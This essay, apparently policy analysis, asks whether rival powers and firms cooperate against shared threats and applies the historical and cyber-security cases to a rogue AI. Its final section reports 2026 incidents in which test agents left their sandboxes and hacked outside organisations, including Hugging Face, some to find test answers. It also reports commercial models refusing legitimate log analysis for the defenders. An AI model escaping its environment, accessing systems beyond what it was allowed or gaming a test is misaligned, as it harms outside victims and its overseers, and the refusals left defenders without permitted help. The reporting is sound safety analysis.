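China's two main parties cooperated much less well. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, while the Nationalist government was fighting a civil war against the Communists. The Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, wanted to defeat the Communists first and Japan afterwards. In December 1936, one of his generals kidnapped him and held him for two weeks to make him change his mind. The parties formed a united front the next year, after Japan began a full-scale invasion.

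The front was mostly nominal. Communist troops joined the national army in name but kept their own commanders. In January 1941, Nationalist forces attacked a Communist army of about 9,000 men and killed or captured most of them. A senior Nationalist, Wang Jingwei, had already defected and was leading a government under Japanese control. Both parties expected to fight each other once Japan was gone, so each saved some of its strength for that war. The Communist Party grew from about 40,000 members in 1937 to more than a million in 1945. Chiang was right to worry about relative gains, because the Communists won the civil war in 1949.

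### Vaccines, convoys and a missing warning

In 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home, but cases kept arriving from neighbouring countries. The campaign made slow progress until 1967, when the WHO intensified it under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. The United States provided money and experts, and ran a large vaccination programme in West and Central Africa. The two countries were Cold War rivals throughout the campaign. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

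Neither superpower gave up much by taking part. Supplying vaccine revealed no secrets, and protecting children in India gave neither side a military advantage. Each could also stop vaccinating its own population once the disease was gone, which saved the United States far more than it had spent. But cooperation against smallpox had not changed what either government was willing to do to the other, and the end of vaccination left people more vulnerable to smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme before moving to the United States, described secret work to develop such a weapon.

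The navies that fought Somali pirates started much faster. Hijackings rose sharply in 2008, and by early 2009 NATO, the European Union, a separate American-led force, China, Russia and India had all sent ships. The pirates seized vessels of almost any nationality. China and Russia kept their ships under their own command and escorted their own convoys, while officers from the navies met in Bahrain to exchange information and avoid getting in each other's way. China, India and Japan later coordinated their convoy timetables, although China had territorial disputes with the other two.

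Somali pirates carried out 237 attacks in 2011, 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013. The patrols don't explain the whole decline, because many shipping companies also hired armed guards. China gained years of practice in operating far from home, and it opened its first overseas military base in Djibouti in 2017. Its rivals might have objected to China gaining this experience, but nobody at the time thought it was a good reason to let the pirates continue. The pirates were also weak, so mistakes in coordination rarely mattered much.

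Cooperation against COVID-19 failed at the first step, sharing information. Health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019. A few days later, police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about it. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus days before a team in Shanghai published the sequence without official permission on January 11. The authorities closed that team's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. A Chinese government expert publicly confirmed on January 20 that the virus was spreading between people. Partly because of better testing, reported cases rose from 44 on January 3 to more than 7,800 on January 30, when the WHO declared an international emergency.

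International health rules already required governments to report such events within 24 hours of assessing them, but could not force local officials to pass bad news upwards or Beijing to share everything it knew. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence appeared, which shows how useful a single disclosure can be. Late warning explains only part of the failure. Many governments did very little in February 2020, after they had been warned, which is a clear case of underbalancing.

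China and the United States then blamed each other. In March 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, while American officials promoted the theory that it had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Countries competed for masks and later for vaccines. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the hardest question, how to share virus samples and the benefits from them, to a later annex. The United States had announced that it was leaving the WHO and took no part.

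### Why some rivals combined

Recognising the threat was not enough for rivals to cooperate successfully. Most of Europe knew by 1793 that France was dangerous, and every Chinese leader knew what Japan had done in 1931. Trust doesn't explain the successes either, since there was little of it between Churchill and Stalin or between the superpowers that fought smallpox together.

A better explanation is that rivals act together when none of them can secure its own safety through a separate deal with the threat. Napoleon could offer Austria a peace treaty, Hitler could offer Stalin half of Poland, and Qin could offer Chu 600 li of land. These offers worked even though those who made them often broke their word. The alliance against Hitler formed in 1941, when the offers stopped, and the 1814 alliance against Napoleon lasted because its members had promised to refuse them. A virus can't make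 an offer. Pirates could take a ransom for one ship, but they were too disorganised to sell a whole country safe passage.

COVID-19 doesn't fit this explanation, because no country could make a deal with the virus and the rivals still failed to cooperate. In the first weeks the world most needed information, and the people who had it expected to be punished or embarrassed for sharing it. The superpowers' contributions against smallpox, the convoys off Somalia and the American supplies to the Soviet Union exposed very little. Each side could also contribute separately, without letting a rival command its forces or look inside its institutions. So rivals seem to cooperate best when none can escape the danger alone and each can help without revealing much.

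Six cases can suggest this explanation but can't establish it, particularly as anyone comparing them already knows how they ended. The Red Sea offers a partial check, because some of the same navies faced a different threat near the same waters. From November 2023, Yemen's Houthi movement attacked merchant ships in response to Israel's war in Gaza, but it indicated that Chinese and Russian ships could pass safely. The United States organised a naval coalition that December. China did not join, although it had been escorting ships in the area for 15 years. It had other reasons to stay out, including its relations with Iran. Still, its absence is what we would expect under this explanation when an attacker offers to spare some of its potential opponents.

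The Chinese united front is harder to classify. Neither the Nationalists nor the Communists as a whole made a deal with Japan, and each could fight separately, yet they cooperated badly. Both expected their civil war to resume as soon as Japan left. Britain and the Soviet Union also expected to be rivals after 1945, but neither expected the other to overthrow its government within months. The contrast supports the argument from wargames that rivals would find joint defence easier if they first guaranteed each other's survival.

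### How far the comparison holds

A rogue AI could act faster than any of these threats. The quickest alliances among rival powers took 18 days to form in 1815 and 20 days in 1941, and in both cases the parties already had armies and ambassadors in place. If a rogue AI doubled the number of its copies every three days, it would have 64 times as many after 18 days. Defeating Napoleon at Waterloo then took three more months, and defeating Germany took nearly four years. The earlier coalitions could lose several times and try again, which might not be possible against an opponent that grows while its enemies recover.

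They could try again partly because of geography. The French army couldn't cross the English Channel, so Britain survived every defeat on the continent and could pay for the next coalition. Computer networks have no such barrier, though a company or government could create one by keeping some capable AI systems and backups completely disconnected, starting before the emergency. Kaufman and colleagues also note that outside powers, mainly Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered the European contest and restored the balance, but there is no such outside power to join a fight against a rogue AI.

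Distance also affects who feels threatened. Kaufman and colleagues expect a rising power's neighbours to resist it first, while distant states leave the work to them. Every country with data centres is in effect a neighbour of a rogue AI, so fewer governments could reasonably think themselves safe. But a rogue AI needs no territory, and Levy and Thompson's results suggest that states react strongly to a power that takes land and much less to one that mainly wants access to markets. An AI that rented computing power and traded for what it needed might look more like the second kind, at least until it was strong enough to take things by force.

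Smallpox and COVID-19 are better comparisons than the wars for a rogue AI that can copy itself. Health workers could eradicate smallpox because almost every infected person developed a visible rash, no animal carried the virus, and a vaccine gave lasting protection. They could find each case and vaccinate the people around it. COVID-19 cases were harder to find because people who felt well could spread the virus. A rogue AI would probably be hard to find too, and unlike either virus it could watch the search and move. As with smallpox, clearing it from most countries would not be enough.

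Except, in part, for COVID-19, none of the six threats was easily mistaken for a rival's weapon at the start. Napoleon's soldiers wore uniforms, and pirates demanded ransoms. COVID-19 led to accusations between governments within three months. A rogue AI built by one of the rivals and running on hacked computers would invite such accusations on the first day.

Rivals might find it easier to unite against a rogue AI than against past threats. Few of those were hostile to everyone, but a rogue AI might be, in a way that people could eventually see. The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, came fairly close, attacking Americans, Russians, Iranians and most of its neighbours. The United States and Russia both bombed it, but they ran separate campaigns in Syria, and their main agreement there was on how to keep their aircraft from colliding. They supported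 opposite sides in the civil war, and many of Russia's early strikes hit other rebel groups.

The United States and Russia passed each other warnings about the Islamic State. Vladimir Putin thanked Donald Trump in December 2017 for American intelligence that had helped stop an attack in St Petersburg, and again in December 2019 for a similar warning. The warnings continued after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the war, in which the United States was arming Ukraine, made them harder to believe. In early March 2024, the United States warned that extremists planned to attack concerts and other large gatherings in Moscow. On March 19, Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail meant to frighten Russians. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, and the Islamic State claimed responsibility.

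## Cyber defence: what happens when competing firms share threat intelligence

Computer security companies warn their competitors about attacks every day, which hostile governments rarely do. These companies sell similar products to the same customers and could keep what they learn about attackers to themselves, but many share it. Their record is therefore useful evidence about whether rivals would help each other find a rogue AI and raise the alarm.

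### What companies share

The simplest threat intelligence consists of *indicators*, which are traces that a computer can check for automatically. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, lists network addresses, domain names and file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents, so that altering the file changes the code). Companies also share attack methods, such as how an intruder gets from a stolen password to a company's backups. Methods take more work to use but stay useful for longer, because an attacker can rent a new address in minutes but may need months to learn a new way of working. Information about unpatched flaws is the most sensitive, because anyone who learns of a flaw before a fix exists can use it to attack.

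In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged each major industry to set up an *Information Sharing and Analysis Center*, or ISAC, where its companies could report break-ins and learn from those at other companies. Governments also run automated threat feeds, and groups of security companies have formed private alliances. Some of the most urgent sharing happens in informal trust groups, often email lists whose managers vet every new member.

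### Why a competitor might share

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each choose how much to spend on security. Each passes on a fraction of what it learns. In the simplest version, the company receiving the information benefits as much as if it had spent that fraction of the other's security spending itself.

Suppose companies A and B would each spend 10 if neither shared, but each shares half of what it learns with the other. Each then needs to spend only 10 minus half of what the other spends, or about 6.7. The table shows what happens if one or both stop sharing. A's spending is listed first, lower numbers are better, and both companies are equally secure in every case.

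| | B shares half | B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares half** | 6.7, 6.7 | 10, 5 |
| **A shares nothing** | 5, 10 | 10, 10 |

If B shares, A saves 1.7 by withholding, because B then has to do more of its own research and A still gets half of the results. If B withholds, A gains nothing by sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies free to choose how much to share will share nothing unless somebody gives them a further incentive. The companies in this model aren't even rivals, since neither gains when the other suffers a break-in.

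In the model, sharing always reduces a company's total costs, but it doesn't always make the company more secure. With its partner's help, a company could spend less and be as secure as it was before. Its security improves only if, at that lower level of spending, one more dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected losses.

In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a break-in is 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is a company's own spending and y is the help it receives. If a break-in costs 100, a company working alone spends 9 and has a 10% chance of one. If two such companies share three-quarters of what they learn with each other, each spends 4 and the chance falls to 5%. In another example, a company that receives help cuts its own spending so much that the chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. AI developers that receive good warnings about a rogue AI might similarly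 guard their own systems a little less.

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each company for its partners' losses, minus a fixed refund, so that it treats those losses as its own. The scheme requires an organiser who can verify every loss. They also cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after a security incident, while about 48% said theirs told nobody.

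Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition for customers. Two companies choose their security spending and how much to share, and then set their prices. Demand for A's product shifts by:

t₁ − m·t₂ + d·s₂·t₂ − g

Here t₁ is A's security spending, t₂ is B's, and s₂ is the fraction of B's information that it shares. B's spending draws some customers away from A, by an amount that depends on m. But the information B shares makes customers more confident in A's product, by an amount that depends on d. The last term, g, is the business A loses when information it has shared leaks.

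A's own sharing enters this formula only as a cost, through g. Sharing can still increase A's profit because it makes B's product more attractive. B then raises its price, which lets A raise its own without losing as many customers. The key condition is that d is above zero, meaning that customers value a product more when its maker receives a competitor's security information. If d is negative, neither company shares anything. The loss from leaks must also be small when a company first starts to share.

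The benefit of sharing grows as the two companies' products become more alike, so close competitors may have more reason to share than companies that barely compete. Relative-gains theory suggests the opposite. The two differ because both companies in this model profit from higher prices, and two armies have no equivalent.

For AI developers, d could be positive or negative. Customers might trust all developers' products more if they hear that developers exchange warnings, or less if they hear that a model has escaped. Leaks could also harm the developers that share information. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a security company that cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, in 2003. The company complained that CERT had passed its reports of software flaws to potential competitors.

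### A free feed with few contributors

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary government programme, in 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The last column includes defensive measures as well as indicators.

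| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared intelligence depended mostly on one participant at a time. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had shared about nine million items stopped taking part, which SC World attributes to security concerns. It recovered in 2024 because one company joined in March and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. This resembles the alliance in which the largest member pays for nearly everything, except that here the main contributor could leave at any time.

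The inspector general blamed the loss of participants on CISA's weak efforts to recruit and keep them. Free-riding is another plausible explanation, because participants received the same feed whether or not they contributed. Poor information may also have driven some away. An earlier review found that the information participants received in 2019 and 2020 "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. For the 2025 review, only 10 of the 135 participants that the inspector general approached replied. Those that gave their views called the programme useful, but the 10 were probably among the keenest participants.

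Paying for intelligence doesn't guarantee good coverage either. *A different cup of TI?* compared two leading vendors' feeds with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they tracked, the overlap averaged only 2.5–4.0%. Indicators that appeared in both vendors' feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average.

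If the two vendors' findings were independent, this would mean that each had found only about 2.5–4% of these attackers' traces, and that it would take 17 to 27 such vendors to find half of them. True coverage is probably higher, because vendors with different customers see different attacks and some indicators may be mistakes. Still, the result suggests that rivals who pooled their evidence on a rogue AI would learn a lot that none of them knew alone.

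### Rivals against a worm

In November 2008, a worm called Conficker (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but many people hadn't installed it. Every day, the infected computers all generated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of these names to command millions of machines.

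Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated its lists of domain names, so they could register the names first. The security company FireEye had recently tried this against another network of hijacked computers, but couldn't afford to continue for more than about two weeks. By January 2009, a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how others realised that the world's defence against the worm depended heavily on one person.

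In early February, Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that run .com, .org and other domains formed what became the Conficker Working Group. Symantec, McAfee, Kaspersky and other direct competitors joined. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, waived its fees. The Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block names under China's .cn domain, which the group had expected to be difficult. But they kept the data they collected on their own servers, and attempts to exchange data between China and the United States caused friction. As in the smallpox campaign and the convoys off Somalia, each side could help without revealing much to the other.

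Microsoft announced the group on February 12. Four days later, a new version of the worm appeared that could receive updates without contacting any of the listed names. Another version followed within weeks. It was set to generate 50,000 names a day across more than 100 countries' domains from April 1, and it let infected computers pass updates directly to each other. The group had less than three weeks to organise a response. ICANN contacted the operators of all these domains, and most agreed to help, although some wanted a court order first.

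Blocking the names was a weakest-link task. With the older versions, the author could use a single missed name to reach almost every infected computer that was online. The group missed a few names in March, which helped the author upgrade nearly a million computers to the new version. Each computer with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so the author could reach about 1% of them in a day through a single missed name, but those computers could then pass the update to others.

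Nothing happened on April 1. A week later, the author used the direct connections between infected computers to install fake antivirus software on some of them, probably for a paying criminal group, but the large attack that many experts had feared never came.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review paid for by the US government, reports that nearly every member interviewed thought the group had kept the worm's author from controlling it. The review isn't independent, because it drew on interviews with 15 members, who also commented on the draft. According to the review, the worm's author also doesn't seem to have tried very hard. The evidence that rivals can work together is much stronger than the evidence that they stopped the author, because the group blocked tens of thousands of domain names a day for months.

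The members were harsher about the rest of the effort. Between five and thirteen million computers still had the worm's older versions a year after it appeared, and some members called the cleanup an "absolute failure". Government agencies took information from the group but gave little back. Everyone was a volunteer, so nobody could order anyone to double-check a list, and many were exhausted after a few months. Competition also caused trouble. Members quarrelled over who was talking to the press, and some worried that companies would use data about infected computers to sell cleaning services. One member thought Zeus, malware used by thieves, had grown so large because everybody was busy with Conficker.

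### Contribute or lose access

Four competing security firms, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, started the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014. It became an independent non-profit in 2017, with two more competitors, Check Point and Cisco, joining as founders. According to The Hans India (2017), the alliance's new platform required members to automate their contributions and meet a daily minimum. Members earned more credit for unique information that came with an explanation of the attack, and the alliance planned to give more access to members whose contributions were more valuable.

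A rule like this can solve the problem in Gordon and colleagues' model. In the earlier example, when B kept sharing, A spent 6.7 if it shared and 5 if it withheld. If A loses access to B's information by withholding its own, it has to spend 10, so sharing is cheaper. Neither company needs to rely on the other's goodwill, as long as somebody can check what each contributes.

Checking how much information a member shares is easier than checking how valuable it is. A member could meet a daily minimum with thousands of routine file hashes and keep its best discovery for its own customers, which is presumably why the alliance rewards unique information. Members also share some major findings before publishing them. In May 2018, for example, Cisco told other members about VPNFilter, malware that had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices, so they could prepare protection for their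 customers.

The alliance has been a non-profit for nine years, an anniversary that Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, recently celebrated. But no published study seems to have measured how much more the alliance's members share because of the contribution rule.

In an emergency, excluding a company that contributed too little also endangers the other firms. Without warnings, that company becomes an easier target, and an intruder can use it to reach everyone else. As several members of the Conficker group pointed out, nobody can control who gets infected, so defenders eventually have to share information with people they don't trust. Rivals could reserve detailed analysis for contributors and still send urgent warnings to everyone.

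### Hosts, rules and trust

The Conficker group stored its data at Georgia Tech, a university that had no security products to sell. Companies could decide who saw their data, and no competitor controlled the collection. The Cyber Threat Alliance's separate staff and legal status serve a similar purpose. A host for AI developers would need to be even more neutral, because a university or company in one country might not seem neutral to a government in another.

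Limits on how members can reuse shared information help reduce what rivals can gain from it beyond protection. CI-ISAC (2026), an Australian sharing centre, requires members to share frankly, but only for cyber security, and to correct anything that turns out to be wrong. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, members of the financial industry's centre can't pass information labelled amber or red outside the membership. The centre also sends out reports without naming the company that supplied them, so a bank can report a break-in without identifying itself to competitors.

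Such rules can be hard to enforce. The European Central Bank's sharing group for financial companies makes decisions by consensus, and the ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook* states that it creates no legally enforceable obligations. Members have to rely partly on personal trust and on each other's wish to stay in the group. Personal trust worked well at the start of the effort against the Conficker worm, because most of the core members already knew each other. By one member's estimate, 80–90% of the people involved had also worked on other such efforts. But the same closeness kept useful people out, including a researcher who spent more than a month outside the official group.

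Personal trust is also hard to extend. By late March 2009, the main email list had at least 300 people on it, and Piscitello doubts that anyone knew all of them. The group responded by splitting into smaller ones for analysis, domain names and other tasks, and vetting people again for each. Almost everyone interviewed thought this was right and should have happened sooner, although the smaller groups didn't always tell each other what they were doing.

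Shared threat intelligence isn't much use if it arrives late. The Conficker group could prepare for April 1 only because researchers had analysed the new version within weeks. Piscitello notes that because the worm's list of domains changed daily, even a one-day wait for a court order could delay the response.

### What would change with a rogue AI

A rogue AI would probably change its traces much faster than Conficker's author did. Suppose half of the addresses it uses today are still in use tomorrow, half of those the day after, and so on. A feed that delivers a list of these addresses within an hour loses about 3% of its value, but one that takes a month, like the second vendor's, is almost useless. File hashes would be even less reliable, because changing one of a model's billions of numbers produces a new hash.

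Rivals would therefore need to share signs that are harder to change. A large model needs expensive chips and somebody to pay for them, so cloud companies' usage and payment records might stay useful for longer than lists of addresses, though those records also contain customers' secrets.

The developer whose model escaped would have the most useful information, but sharing it would mean admitting a serious failure. The closest parallel in the Conficker case was Microsoft, because the worm used a flaw in its software. But Microsoft had already announced the flaw and released a fix, so it could lead the defence without admitting anything new, while an AI developer might have no fix to offer.

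Leaving out the company's name would protect an AI developer less than it protects a bank. Perhaps only three or four companies could have built a given frontier model, whereas thousands of banks could have suffered a given break-in, and a competitor's engineers might recognise whose model it was. The leading developers can already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but that doesn't make a disclosure less embarrassing.

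Contribution rules would do little to fix this. They suit attacks that happen every day, when each company regularly has something to share. A developer might see signs of a rogue AI once in several years, and it could meet a daily minimum with routine data while keeping that discovery secret. A duty to report particular events would fit better, although someone would have to be able to detect violations.

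The rogue AI might also read the warnings. Some members of the Conficker group feared that the worm's author was following the main email list. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a hacker who intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details publicly. If each member of a list has a 1% chance of having a compromised account, the chance that at least one account is compromised is about 95% for a list of 300 people and about 11% for a core group of 12. Small groups are therefore better for discussing plans, while long lists are best kept for warnings that would still be useful if the rogue AI saw them.

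An intruder that can write to a shared feed could do more harm than one that only reads it. It could report an honest company's servers as hostile, causing other companies' automatic defences to block them. Even without sabotage, the Conficker group occasionally shut down legitimate websites by mistake, and one of the domain names the worm was due to contact belonged to Southwest Airlines. If one contributor supplies most of a feed, as in the American programme in 2024, an intruder could corrupt most of the data by compromising that contributor alone.

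The Conficker group succeeded by cutting the worm off from its author, so millions of computers stayed infected but received no instructions. A rogue AI wouldn't need instructions, and any copy that still had enough computing power could keep working. Defenders would therefore have to find and remove the copies, which is the part of the job the Conficker group did worst. Its members regretted not contacting internet providers about infected customers sooner and more systematically. For a rogue AI, the equivalent would be to agree in advance with cloud companies on who can shut down a suspect machine and how much evidence they need.

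## What AI developers did when dangers crossed company lines in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test got into other organisations' computers several times. Each agent had an operator that could shut it down and wanted to, so none was fully rogue. But for about a week in July, one company was investigating an AI intruder without knowing whose it was, and the company that owned the agents responsible didn't know they were involved. How the two companies found out is the closest example so far of a real test of joint defence.

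### Two investigations of one intruder

Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. The table mostly follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| July 5–7 | Finds that agents have taken over an internal service, shuts it down and resumes testing | Not yet involved |
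| July 11–13 | Unaware of the break-in | Detects the break-in and stops it |
| July 16 | Still unaware of its own part | Announces the break-in without knowing whose AI it was |
| July 17 | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Still investigating |
| July 19 | Gets an alert about agents in its own network | Still investigating |
| July 20 | Finds stolen Hugging Face logins and asks the company to replace them | Answers that it has already replaced two of them because of the break-in |
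| July 21 | Publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible | Works with OpenAI on the investigation |

Hugging Face noticed the intruder with help from an AI system that sorts its security alerts. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the break-in ended, while it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, said it didn't know which model was involved, and advised users to replace their access keys. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

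Hugging Face raised the alarm quickly, at some risk to its reputation, unlike the hesitant companies in the volunteer's dilemma. But a company can't easily keep quiet when its customers may need to change their passwords, so victims are probably more willing to speak than bystanders or owners.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop its agents. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the more serious discovery of July 5, OpenAI reported a software flaw to the vendor and resumed testing two days later. The people in charge of incident response didn't yet understand that the agents had been passing messages to each other. These teams worked for one company and had no commercial reason to hide anything from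 each other, but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. Rivals would need a much better system to warn each other in time.

The two companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17 because it feared that it was one of the victims. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI, gives the date as July 16. Three days after first making contact, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face again to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

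If Hugging Face had that server name by July 17 and had mentioned it in the first exchange, the companies could have saved three days. The delay mattered because the source of the attack was still running. On July 19, agents in other tests again gained extensive access to OpenAI's internal network. Hugging Face had removed the intruder from its systems a week earlier, but only OpenAI could shut it down.

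A simple routine might have worked faster. A company that finds an unknown AI intruder could privately send a few of the intruder's traces to each leading developer and ask whether anyone recognises them. There are so few leading developers that this could take just an afternoon. But the victim would be telling the intruder's owner what it knows, which is dangerous if the owner sent the intruder deliberately. On July 13, Hugging Face had no way to rule out criminals or a government, so it was reasonable to call the police before contacting competitors.

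### Owning up

OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it saw the link, and told the public the next day. This is encouraging, though by then OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident secret, because Hugging Face had OpenAI's server name in its records and had already gone to the authorities. A company that held the only evidence could more easily stay silent.

Anthropic's conduct that month is better evidence about that choice. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and on July 30 disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. In August it found a fourth, in records that the first search had missed. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic says that it notified everyone affected. It might have been able to keep at least some of this quiet, though OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier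 had probably made admitting it less embarrassing, since the first company to confess has the most to lose.

The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't notice it for about seven months. An agreement to share warnings wouldn't have helped during that time, because Anthropic had none to share. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the summer's incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, while Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet. Martin thinks "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Joint defence therefore failed at the first of its four steps (detect, report, decide, act), before rivalry could have any effect.

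Misunderstandings between friendly organisations contributed too. On August 4, OpenAI disclosed that its testing partner Irregular had found another case, in which models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in the test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the companies hadn't fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Rivals improvising a joint operation could easily have more serious misunderstandings than these partners had about internet access in a planned test.

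After July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperated fairly well. OpenAI (2026) describes a joint investigation, contributions to Hugging Face's report, and special access to OpenAI's models for Hugging Face's defenders. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI publicly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also quotes him as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. That belief made cooperation easier, and it would be harder to hold about a foreign military contractor.

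They still disagreed about how much OpenAI should reveal. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Delangue wanted OpenAI to publish complete traces of its agents' actions so that all researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million, which eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* describes as computing resources for cyber defence. OpenAI promised a technical report but didn't publicly agree to either request at the time. eWeek points out that the operator has a fuller record than the victim, which sees only what happens on its own systems.

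In the first weeks, Hugging Face, the victim, told the public far more than OpenAI, the agents' owner. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. Executives at other AI companies pressed for more, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI later gave a talk at a security conference, published a detailed report, and arranged an independent review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Much of this could help other developers prevent a similar escape, but it would have come too late for anyone trying to catch agents that were still spreading.

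### Help from a Chinese model

To understand the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It started with leading commercial models, but they refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safety guardrails couldn't distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody planning one. Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

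Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. It then did in hours what would usually take days, without sending the logs, which mentioned stolen passwords and keys, to an outside company.

The incumbent systems that the defensive argument relies on were available, and Anthropic presumably did not want Hugging Face to lose, but a rule against helping hackers kept those systems from assisting the defense. The attacking agents had no such restriction because OpenAI had turned off its safeguards for the test. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face was more cautious, saying that the episode was not an argument against safety measures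 and that defenders should choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

GLM-5.2's part in the defence wasn't really cooperation between rivals. Z.ai had already published the model, so it didn't have to agree to anything, and it learned nothing about Hugging Face's systems. That helps in an emergency, when there may be no time to build trust. A government also couldn't have withdrawn Hugging Face's copy. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* notes that American export controls had taken Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June, so a defender who relied on that model could have lost access during an attack.

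One drawback is that a rogue AI can download the same open-weight model and use it without restrictions. Another is that the defender has to trust a model that a foreign company trained. If Hugging Face had suspected a Chinese intruder, it would have had to consider whether a Chinese model might overlook some of the evidence. No sign of this has emerged with GLM-5.2, but a government agency might well have refused to use it.

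Developers can reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance and giving them versions of their models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, but only after the break-in. Approving thousands of hospitals, banks and small software firms would take much longer. A rogue AI could also apply, using a stolen identity and a plausible story about being under attack.

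### A faster response in London

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident less than two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in ended. It was running a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm.

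The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and within about an hour it ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It then told GitHub, the code-sharing site where the most serious activity took place. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. AISI published its report on August 4.

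AISI could act much faster than OpenAI and Hugging Face because it was investigating its own test, so it knew at once which models were running, who had started them and how to stop them. But it took three days to discover the problem, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. In the meantime, a volunteer who maintained some of the targeted software had to recognise the agent's contribution as malicious and reject it.

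AISI also had less reason than a company to be secretive. It sells no models, so it could report on two competitors' systems in one document without seeming to want either's customers. But it had to admit that its own choices had contributed to the incident, and did so at some length. In October, Anthropic and AISI each published a further analysis on the same day. AISI (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) each describe the other analysis as independent. Two separate analyses of the same evidence are more convincing than one from the company whose model misbehaved, and rivals could ask for the same arrangement when a competitor reports that its escaped model is harmless.

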